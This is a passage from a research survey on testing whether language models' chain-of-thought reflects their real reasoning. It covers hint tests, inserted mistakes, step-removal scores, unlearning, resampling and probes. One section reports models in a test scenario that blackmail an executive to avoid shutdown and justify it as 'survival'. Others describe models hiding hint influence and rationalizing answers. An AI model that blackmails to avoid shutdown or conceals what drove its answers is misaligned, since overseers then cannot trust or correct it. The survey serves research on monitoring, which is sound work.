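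The overall disclosure rates were 74.4% with the keyword search, 82.6% with the panel method and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. The keyword search figure is uncertain, because Young's results for the separate hint types give an overall rate of about 82%. This doesn't affect the gap between the panel method and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Hint | What the model reads | Cases | Keywords, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
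|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question list B as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects B | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical | B comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

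The scorers disagreed most about hints attributed to a professor. In 883 cases, the panel method counted a chain as disclosing the hint and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened only twice. In a typical chain, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and reports reaching B as well. The panel method's keyword search counted this as disclosure because the chain mentioned the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 did not, because it judged that the argument was independent and the professor was not the reason for the answer. The panel had instructions to apply the same strict standard, but chains that matched the keyword search were never passed to it.

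Young considers both readings defensible, and which is better depends on what the reader needs. Someone screening answers for outside influence needs only the mention, which is enough to prompt a second look. Someone who wants to know why the model chose B would be misled. The chain mentions the professor, but the claim to have reached B independently is probably false, because the same model chose a different answer without the hint.

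The choice of scorer can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method (98.9%) but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third with the same switch. No people labelled the chains, so we can't tell from this data which scorer was more accurate. If two studies used different scorers, a gap of ten or twenty points between their results may therefore not reflect any difference between the models.

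### How an unmentioned hint can act through the written steps

Suppose a professor's suggestion makes a model look for evidence in favour of B. The model writes down two real considerations that support B, gives them too much weight and concludes B. Its chain of thought fails the hint test because it never mentions the professor, even though the model used every step. Zaman and Srivastava argue that many failures are like this. They call such a chain incomplete, because no short text can list everything that influenced a computation spread across a network.

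They tested this with three small models on three sets of reasoning questions. At least 80% of the chains failed the hint test in every setting, much as in earlier work. In many settings, replacing the failed chain with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so the text had been doing something. They then measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the text by combining questions and chains from different runs:

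- The *direct effect* is how much more likely the hinted answer becomes when the hint is in the question but the chain comes from the run without it.
- The *indirect effect* is how much more likely it becomes when the question has no hint but the chain comes from the run with it.

For example, suppose the model gives B a 10% probability with the plain question and its original chain. If adding the professor to the question while keeping that chain raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If pairing the plain question with the chain the model wrote when the question included the professor raises it from 10% to 45%, the indirect effect is 35 points, even though that chain never mentions a professor.

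With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets for Llama-3-8B, but smaller on two for Gemma-3-4B. When the hint was an answer key in the metadata, most of the effect was direct. Results for two larger models were more mixed. In one of them, Qwen-3-32B, the chains written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

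These results show that a chain can affect the answer without naming the hint, but they don't show that the model worked out the answer in the chain. A model could settle on B as soon as it reads the professor's opinion, write an argument that ends in B, and then copy B from its own last line. The indirect effect would be large even though the argument was a rationalization. To tell a rationalization from reasoning that produced the answer, researchers need to know when the model settled on its answer and which steps it used.

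Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, the chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B. They take the increase as evidence that single chains are often incomplete. But the chance rises with more attempts whenever a model sometimes mentions the hint. A model that mentions it 10% of the time has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts, but this doesn't make the other 90% of its chains more faithful. The chance hardly rose for the other two kinds of hint, which Zaman and Srivastava consider evidence that the increase isn't just an effect of more attempts. This could also happen if the models almost never mentioned those hints.

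Their judge model was also weak. Its labels matched their own annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the chains it labeled as mentioning the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of all the chains that mentioned it. Agreement can be high despite such errors when most chains belong to one category. They repeated two of their other tests on chains that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

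Models may leave a hint out of their reasoning because mentioning it doesn't help them reach an answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that statements in a chain of thought usually serve some function, and that admitting an influence often serves none. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, similarly describes the chain of thought as more of a scratchpad than a narrative.

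A failed hint test therefore proves that the model left a known cause of its answer out of the chain, provided that the answer didn't change by chance and the scorer read the chain correctly. It doesn't prove that the written steps had no effect on the answer. The same limit applies when these chains are used as labelled examples to train detectors, as in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026).

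A pass is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model can credit the professor and then add five steps that had no effect on its answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a procedure wrapped around a model is guaranteed to score 100%, as long as the model always gives the same response to the same prompt and a helper model correctly recognizes whether an explanation credits the hint.

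### Paired questions with nothing planted

Real prompts seldom contain a leaked answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unstated influences without adding any. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", chosen so that exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. A model that answers no to both is wrong about one of them, and if it does this consistently, something other than the facts is probably affecting its answers.

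Gemini 2.5 Flash did this when comparing the locations of a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200. In one of those responses, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might seem reasonable on its own, but the model used whichever one led to no.

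Arcuschin and colleagues gave 4,834 such pairs to 15 then-leading models and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean toward yes or no by at least 5 points. And it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

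GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.4%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. The lowest rates are hard to interpret because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous. When they collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

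Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed to disclose three-quarters of the hints that Chen and colleagues gave it. The two percentages have different denominators, since the hint test counts only answers that a hint changed, while the paired test counts every pair. The paired test also detects only influences strong enough to produce contradictory answers. Still, the contrast shows why a 25% disclosure rate doesn't mean that 75% of a model's ordinary reasoning is unfaithful.

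Even a contradictory pair doesn't show that the model ignored its written steps. In about half of the flagged pairs, the model changed its facts without switching arguments, for example by giving the same film two different release dates. It may then have answered by comparing the dates it had written. If so, the steps produced the answer, and the unstated influence affected the facts. The wording of the question might also have led the model to recall different dates, without any preference for yes or no. Arcuschin and colleagues think a preference is more likely, because the changes tend to favour the same answer. Their clearest evidence is that, in a typical model, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed in 18% of flagged pairs.

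## Changing the written steps and watching the answer

A model that fails the hint test may still have used every step it wrote. To find out, researchers change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. They may delete a step, insert a mistake, reword the text, or have the model rewrite everything after a certain point. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several of these tests, and much of the later work builds on them.

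### Mistakes, paraphrases and dots

Lanham's team tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. To insert a mistake, they had another language model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning so that it was wrong. They then discarded everything after that sentence and let the tested model continue. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures and answered 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

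Adding a mistake to the written reasoning changed the answer roughly half the time on algebra problems but only about 7% of the time on easy science questions, averaged over different positions in the chain. Without any written reasoning, the model got 28% of the algebra problems and 96% of the science questions right, so it seems to have followed the text more where it needed it more. But need doesn't fully explain the results, because mistakes also changed about 31% of the answers on a set of logic questions, where writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

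Some of these answers would probably have changed anyway, because the model generated the rest of the reasoning again, with some randomness in the wording. Its answers are likely to vary most on questions that are hard for it. As with hints, a fair estimate would subtract the changes that occur when the model continues from the same point with no mistake added.

For the paraphrasing test, another model reworded the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, and the tested model continued from there. The researchers left the end alone because the last sentences nearly always state the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the model was not storing useful information in its exact wording. Replacing the whole chain with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over answering without reasoning, so the benefit of a chain of thought did not come just from the extra computation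 that more tokens allow.

### When a model recovers from a mistake

If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have read the text and detected the mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* therefore sorts the results into three outcomes: *error propagation*, where the model follows the mistake to a wrong answer; *self-correction*, where it points out the mistake and recovers; and *silent bypass*, where it continues as if the mistake were not there. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, after researchers inserted mistakes into chains that had led it to correct answers.

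| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable. Two people labelled 500 of the continuations and agreed every time on whether a mistake had propagated. But the judge model's split between silent bypass and self-correction depended heavily on its prompt. The share of silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions.

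Mistakes propagated more often on harder tasks, and differences in the kind of mistake don't seem to explain this. Changed numbers propagated 3.9% of the time in grade-school math and 64.5% of the time in a harder arithmetic task. A model is also more likely to fail a hard question on a second try, whatever the text contains, which could account for some of the increase. But the continuations that went wrong reused more of the inserted words than those that bypassed the mistakes, so the mistakes themselves probably had an effect.

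*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* goes further than its evidence when it concludes that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. The question stays in the model's input, so if a written step has a 7 where the question has a 2, the model can still take the 2 from the question. It might have used the written number if that number had been right. The paper argues that making the model continue from the mistake is better than asking for the answer in a new turn, which encourages the model to start again from the question. Continuing may make this less likely, but the model can still go back to the question.

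Researchers also disagree about how to score a recovery. *RFEval* (2026) counts an open correction as faithful and a silent one as unfaithful. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first step in 30 chains of thought, counted every unchanged answer as a violation, and found a violation rate of 77%. Khanzadeh notes that the model often identified the contradiction in later steps and returned to its original view. A model that writes "that premise is wrong" and explains why would pass *RFEval*'s test but fail Khanzadeh's. *RFEval*'s rule makes more sense, since an open correction shows the reader why the inserted claim did not affect the answer.

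### The step-removal score

Deleting a step avoids putting false statements in front of the model. A common score deletes each step in turn and averages the effect on the probability of the original answer:

S = (1/n) × Σ [P(a | q, C) − P(a | q, C without sᵢ)]

Here q is the question, C is the chain of n steps, sᵢ is the step the researcher deletes, and a is the answer the model gave with the full chain. A high score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning.

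Suppose a model solves the triangle problem from earlier, with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, in three steps:

1. The squares of the legs are 25 and 144, which add up to 169.
2. The hypotenuse is therefore 13 cm.
3. The perimeter is the sum of the three sides.

The table gives invented probabilities of the answer 30 for two models that wrote these same steps. One model needs the 13 on the page because it can't take the square root and add up the sides without writing something in between. The other can do both at once.

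| Text in front of the model | Model that needs the written 13 | Model that can work out the 13 again |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Without step 1 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Without step 2 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Without step 3 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Average drop (the score) | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The drops average 0.22 for the first model (0.02, 0.60 and 0.04) and 0.02 for the second (0.01, 0.04 and 0.01). By this score, the second model's written reasoning appears to have almost no effect on its answers.

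But the second model may have used step 2 just as much as the first model did. It could have read the 13 and added it to the other two sides when the number was on the page, and worked it out again only when the researcher deleted it. Deleting a step tests whether a model can do without it, which is different from whether the model used the step when it was there.

The score can also be too high. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* points out that a model that has really solved a problem can recover when steps are deleted, while a rationalization tightly tied to a predetermined answer may break down. In the paper's data, the score tended to be higher for reasoning that people judged less faithful.

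Deleting a step may also leave the answer unchanged because other steps repeat its content. If step 3 had read "5 + 12 + 13 = 30", deleting step 2 would have left both the 13 and the answer in the text. Long chains often contain such repetition. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing or paraphrasing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to redundancy, which let the model recover the answer from other steps.

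### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, designed a score that gives credit to redundant steps. They distinguish two ways a step can contribute. Some steps work only in combination with others, as when a model needs both the radius and the formula to find an area. Others add support for an answer that earlier steps already support, as when a model checks its result by another method. Changing a check has little effect on the answer while the original calculation remains, so a test that changes one step at a time will miss the check's contribution.

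Their solution is to test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once after altering the numbers in them. Let C be the earlier steps, s the step in question, and C′ and s′ the altered versions. Then

True-Thinking Score = ½ × ( |P(a | C, s) − P(a | C, s′)| + |P(a | C′, s) − P(a | C′, s′)| )

The model has to answer immediately after s, so it can't use any reasoning it might have written later. To alter a sentence, the researchers raise or lower each number in it by 1, 2 or 3. If the sentence they are testing has no numbers, they delete it.

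Suppose a model has worked out that the perimeter is 30 and then adds a sentence checking the sum. These invented figures show the probability that it answers 30:

| Earlier steps | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The score is half of 0.62, or 0.31. The bottom row shows that the model can use the check when the earlier steps fail. With only the top row, the check would have looked as if it had no effect on the answer.

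The bottom row alone would not be enough either. A step that gives the correct formula for an area may be essential in the original chain, but it can't make the answer correct if the radius is wrong, so its effect would appear only in the top row. The score also ignores whether a step makes the answer more or less likely, because the model may still use a harmful step.

Zhao and colleagues first tested three small reasoning models on problems from two American math competitions, AMC and AIME, and from the MATH collection. Very few steps scored highly. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, with 6.4% of steps above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. A later version of the paper covers eleven models with up to a trillion parameters and adds commonsense questions, where high scores were also rare. Because the score is continuous, any count of decorative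 steps depends on the cutoff.

The title refers to "aha moments", when a model writes something like "Wait, let me recompute". About 12% of these self-checking steps scored below 0.005 for the Qwen model, and 21% did for a small Nemotron model. In one example, a model calculated the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then wrote that it would calculate this more accurately, used more decimal places and got 4.14 again. Altering the numbers in that check barely affected its answer. When the researchers altered the steps before such low-scoring checks, they could always make the model's answer wrong, even though the checks might contain enough information to correct it.

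To validate the score, Zhao and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates high-scoring steps from those that scored zero. If the score had identified the right steps, pushing the activations along this direction should make the model attend more to a step, and pushing them the other way should make it attend less. On MATH problems, directions based on the full score changed the model's answer in 38% of cases in one test and 62.5% in the other. Directions based only on the version of the score with intact earlier steps changed it in 10% and 41.6%. This supports testing each step in both contexts, but it doesn't prove that the model didn't use any of the low-scoring steps in its original run.

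There are two reasons to think the score labels too many steps decorative. First, the model has to answer immediately after the step. A sentence such as "I should try coordinates instead" may determine everything that follows but give the model little help in answering right away. Second, altering all the earlier numbers makes a correct check conflict with a long series of errors that look consistent. This is a difficult test, and a model that fails it by following the errors may still have used the check when it agreed with the earlier steps.

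Zhao and colleagues also found about as many low-scoring steps on hard AIME problems as on easier ones, whereas *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* found that mistakes propagate much more on hard tasks. These results may not conflict, because a long chain on a hard problem can contain many dead ends and repetitions that each score close to zero, while its answer still depends heavily on a few lines.

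### Steps after the answer has settled

If decorative steps are common, they might cluster after the model has settled on an answer. Li and colleagues examined this in nine open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each step, they used the model's internal activations to estimate how likely it was to give the correct answer. They counted the model as committed when this probability passed 0.3, then checked whether the text had stated the answer yet.

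The two measures matched on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement depended far more on the task than on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it was 91% on explicit logic problems but 28% on planning problems. The lowest agreement was 4%, for Qwen2.5-32B on the planning problems. Li and colleagues classified 58.0% of the 168,302 mismatches as "confabulated" steps, where the text continued but the internal probability barely moved. They also report that 90.1% of the individual confabulated steps they examined changed the probability by less than 0.001, but this is weak confirmation because they chose those steps for how little the probability changed.

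Their experiments on the text are better evidence. When they replaced confabulated steps with other text, accuracy changed by −0.002, well within chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. They also cut chains short at 2,088 confabulated steps, and accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut the same chains at random steps. If the model had still needed that part of the chain to find its answer, cutting there should not have helped.

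Where the chain was cut may explain part of this. Steps that come after the answer has settled tend to be late in the chain, so cutting there leaves more of the reasoning in place than cutting at a random point. The replacement test has the weakness that Zhao and colleagues identified: it leaves the other steps intact, so it would miss a check that matters only when something else has gone wrong. Both tests also cover only steps that met the definition of confabulation, one of five mismatch types. In an audit, 68.4% of the mismatched steps met more than one definition.

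Another limitation is that the estimate of commitment tracks the probability of the *correct* answer, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong one will not appear committed.

Li and colleagues found that chains of thought tended to improve accuracy most where the text and the internal signal agreed least (r = −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and task). The planning problems contributed heavily to this result, and the correlation was not significant when they used ranks. Still, it is a good reason not to treat late or repetitive steps as a sign that the whole chain was for show.

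### Removing the knowledge instead of the text

A model can reconstruct a deleted step because the information is still in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tried to remove the information from the weights. They took one step from a chain, such as a statement of a scientific fact, and briefly trained the model to be less likely to produce it. Then they asked the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changed, they concluded that the model had been relying on the information in that step.

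They tested four small models on multiple-choice questions and compared unlearning with inserting mistakes. Unlearning at least one step changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. On hard science questions, Llama-3-8B changed its answer 40% of the time after unlearning and 16% of the time after a mistake. But on a set of yes-or-no questions, Phi-3 changed its answer 22% of the time after unlearning and 50% of the time after a mistake.

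Training a model to forget one fact might damage much else. To check for this, Tutek and colleagues gave each altered model 20 other questions from the same set, and on average at least 94% of the answers stayed the same. Accuracy on a general test also barely changed. Damage to closely related knowledge would be harder to detect. The answer changed more often when the unlearning was stronger. They take this as a sign that the chains were generally faithful, but stronger unlearning could also change more answers by causing more collateral damage.

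Unlike the other tests, this method checks whether the chain of thought describes knowledge the model used, even if the model never used the text itself. It includes only cases where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, so the model didn't need the text. If the answer changes after unlearning, that suggests the text described such knowledge. An unchanged answer is inconclusive, because the model may have had another valid way to reach it or the unlearning may have failed to remove the targeted knowledge. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

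People were poor at guessing which steps would matter. Their judgments of how strongly a step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning that step.

### Letting the model write the alternative

Resampling avoids inserting text the model didn't write by having the model write the replacement. The researcher removes a sentence and everything after it from the chain of thought, then has the model continue from that point many times. Some continuations start with a sentence that means roughly the same as the original, and others start with something different. If the two groups lead to different answers, the original sentence affected the answer.

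*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses resampling because asking for an immediate answer can miss important early sentences. If a model always writes some crucial fact near the end, it will do badly when forced to answer earlier, so nothing before that fact will seem to help. With resampling, the sentences that mattered most made a plan or expressed uncertainty, for example by backtracking. Sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations mattered less. One would expect almost the opposite from a test that alters numbers and asks for an immediate answer.

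A model can still put back what the researcher took out. If it has lost the sentence "I should check the units", it may write the same thing three lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept resampling each time the content returned. They call the number of attempts needed to get rid of it the sentence's *resilience*, and they measured its importance only in continuations where the content never came back:

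importance = D_KL [ p(outcomes without the content) ‖ p(outcomes with the sentence) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are identical.

They applied this to a scenario in which a model learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The importance of these sentences was only 0.001 to 0.003, although a reader would naturally take them as the motive. With two equally likely outcomes, 0.002 would correspond to a shift of about three percentage points. These sentences were also the easiest kind to remove, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more.

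This suggests that the talk of survival had little effect on the model's behavior. Self-preservation could still be a cause, since a model could be influenced by something it doesn't write down, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge.

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to re-examine unmentioned hints. They took 40 chains in which a model had followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it, then gave the model the same questions without the suggestion, adding each chain one sentence at a time. The wrong answer usually became gradually more likely. They see this as evidence of a real but biased reasoning process. However, the experiment has the same limit as Zaman and Srivastava's, since a rationalization could also become more persuasive line by line.

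Resampling takes a lot of compute. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence in the blackmail experiment. At that rate, a chain of 150 sentences would need 15,000 continuations, plus more if sentences had to be resampled repeatedly to keep their content from returning. The researchers consider the method more suitable for research than for monitoring a model while it works.

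### What a changed answer can and cannot show

Macar and colleagues also measured how much it matters who writes the replacement. They tried to discourage the model from blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. These had little effect on average, whether they were handwritten, came from other models or came from the same model in a different context. When the researchers resampled until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some kinds of sentence the blackmail stopped completely. Inserted sentences often read as out of place, and the model ignored them or quickly moved on.

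Part of the difference may come from content. A sentence the model writes in context can refer to the actual executive and email, and may already commit the model to another plan, while a handwritten expression of doubt is likely to be more general. Even so, a small effect from an edited step is poor evidence that the original step did nothing, because the model may have disregarded text it would never have written.

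A large effect can also mislead. A model that answers 31 when the hypotenuse in its text is changed to 14 may have recalled 30 from memory in its original run, and used the text only once it contradicted that memory. Tutek and colleagues similarly argue that an inserted mistake can lead a model to rely on the false text instead of its real reasoning.

All of these tests except unlearning give the model a different transcript to read. To learn how the model used the original transcript, researchers have to keep the text the same and change the model's internal states. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compares these interventions with text edits.

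## Finding an answer the model has already reached

Boppana and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 what the term "New World Order" meant and gave it four options. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times before answering B. The researchers also used a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from the model's internal activations. The probe predicted B with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything, and the probe's confidence never changed.

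Researchers can use a probe to find when the answer first becomes detectable inside the model, without changing the text as the editing tests do. If the answer is detectable early, the rest of the chain of thought may be performed, but this depends on what the probe has detected and what the later text does.

### Three readings of an unfinished chain

Boppana and colleagues cut chains of thought short at many points and predicted the model's final answer from each unfinished chain in three ways:

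- *The probe* uses the model's activations up to that point.
- *Forced answering* makes the model answer at once. The researchers insert the marker that closes the reasoning and begin the answer themselves, so that the next token should be A, B, C or D. They then read off the probability of each letter.
- *A judge model*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees only the text so far. It predicts which option the model will choose, or answers "N/A" if the text doesn't favour one yet.

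The researchers scored the probe, the forced answers and the judge model against the answer the model eventually gave, whether or not it was correct. If the probe and the forced answers match that answer long before the judge model does, researchers can get the answer from the model before its text reveals it.

The two main models were DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science.

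### Why one token is not enough

The simplest probe predicts the model's answer from the activations at a single token. Averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought on MMLU-Redux, its accuracy was 32%, barely above chance (about 28%). A token might be just a comma or the word "the", and Boppana and colleagues concluded that the model doesn't keep its answer in a readable form at every token.

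Their attention probe can use every token so far. In its simplest form, such a probe gives each token a weight and then predicts the answer from the weighted average:

wᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

prediction = softmax(W Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations at token i, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training determines q, which controls how much weight each token gets, and W, which turns the weighted average of the activations into a score for each option. If the activations at three tokens carry the answer, the probe can learn to rely on those and give little weight to hundreds of others.

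Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on chains cut at random points, each labelled with the model's eventual answer. If they had used only complete chains, the probe could have learned to rely on the closing lines, where models usually state their answer, and would have been little use on a half-finished chain. They trained one probe for each layer of the model and reported the best, which had an average accuracy of 88%.

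A flexible probe might compute the answer itself from information about the question in the activations. To check for this, Boppana and colleagues trained the same probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. This rules out a probe that merely memorizes, but not one that solves the questions, because a random label can't be worked out from the question.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) provides better evidence, using a similar probe trained on Qwen3-8B. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. If the probe had been solving the questions itself, it should have predicted the correct answer more often than the wrong one.

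### The performativity rate

Boppana and colleagues describe performativity informally as the gap between what the probe or a forced answer can predict and what the judge model can. Their performativity rate measures how fast that gap changes. They divide the chain into steps of 5% of its length, fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and average the difference between the slopes:

performativity rate = average of | slope of probe accuracy − slope of judge accuracy |

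Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over the whole chain, while the judge model's rises from 20% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.75, so the rate is 0.60. The model had the answer almost from the start, but it became clear in the text only gradually. If the probe's accuracy instead rises from 30% to 90% and the judge model's from 25% to 85%, both slopes are 0.60 and the rate is zero.

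| Model and questions | Probe against judge model | Forced answer against judge model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the rate is about 35 times as high on the easier questions of MMLU-Redux as on the harder ones of GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it is only about twice as high, so the claim that reasoning on hard questions is genuine rests mainly on DeepSeek-R1.

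The probe may partly explain the weak contrast for GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes only on MMLU-Redux and then applied them to GPQA Diamond, where average accuracy was 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. But forced answering, which involves no training, shows the same weak contrast, so a poor probe can't be the whole explanation.

A rate near zero also doesn't mean that there is no gap. If the probe stayed at 90% and the judge model at 20% for most of a chain, that stretch would add nothing to the rate, although the text would not reveal the answer. Even on GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 often leaned toward its final answer from the start of its reasoning. At that point, the probe, the forced answer or both were right about 60% of the time, whereas at least one of two independent random guesses would be right 44% of the time.

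The judge model's instructions probably widen the early gap, because they forbid it from solving the question and require it to answer "N/A" unless the text clearly leans toward an option. A chain that begins by listing four facts that support B would get an "N/A" even though an attentive reader could already guess the answer.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between easy and hard tasks using a different kind of probe. In one of the 12 tasks, a model had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance, until the model had counted the last digit, and then passed 90%. On simpler tasks, early activations gave some indication of the answer, but Xu and colleagues describe this as a coarse gist based on pattern-matching, not a plan of the reasoning to come.

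### Larger models have the answer sooner

Whether a question is easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux experiment on four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The best probe's average accuracy was 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion, compared with 88% for DeepSeek-R1. In the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. The gap between the probe and the judge model was also smaller in smaller models, especially early on.

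This is probably because larger models know more of the answers. A large model may simply recall an answer that a small model has to work out, so the same questions may produce more performed reasoning as models improve. However, DeepSeek-R1's larger gap between the probe and the text closed sooner than the smaller models' gaps did.

The smaller models differed in base model as well as size, and at 14 and 32 billion parameters the probes for many layers failed to find the answer, perhaps because training was unstable. Han and colleagues also looked for early answers in the 7-billion-parameter model. A quarter of the way through the model's reasoning, their probe scored 29%, compared with 27% for always guessing the most common letter. That probe used only 64 tokens at a time, so it might have missed an answer that a probe with access to the whole chain would have found.

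### Backtracking and "aha" moments

If a model already has its answer, a line such as "Wait, let me reconsider" looks like performance. Boppana and colleagues used the judge model to find backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations in the text. They then separated out the chains in which the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. This was true of 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 chains on MMLU-Redux.

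Chains in which the probe was confident throughout had 2.0 turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. Turning points were therefore about twice as common when the probe wasn't confident throughout, which is a weaker result than the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction.

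This is still evidence that models' expressions of doubt are partly sincere, meaning they accompany real uncertainty about the answer. If models used such phrases at random, the two rates would be the same. But difficult questions could both lower the probe's confidence and cause more backtracking, even if no single "wait" reflected a change at that moment.

In one chain, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python code, and the probe's confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2 rose to about 90%. At step 38, the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, where the line works differently. The text and the probe's prediction then switched to another option at nearly the same time.

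This pattern was not general. Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and looked for turning points within ten steps of each shift. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration after a shift as otherwise. On GPQA Diamond, there was no such link. With GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially with the window and the threshold, so this experiment can't show whether turning points usually follow shifts or help cause them.

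### What stopping early saves

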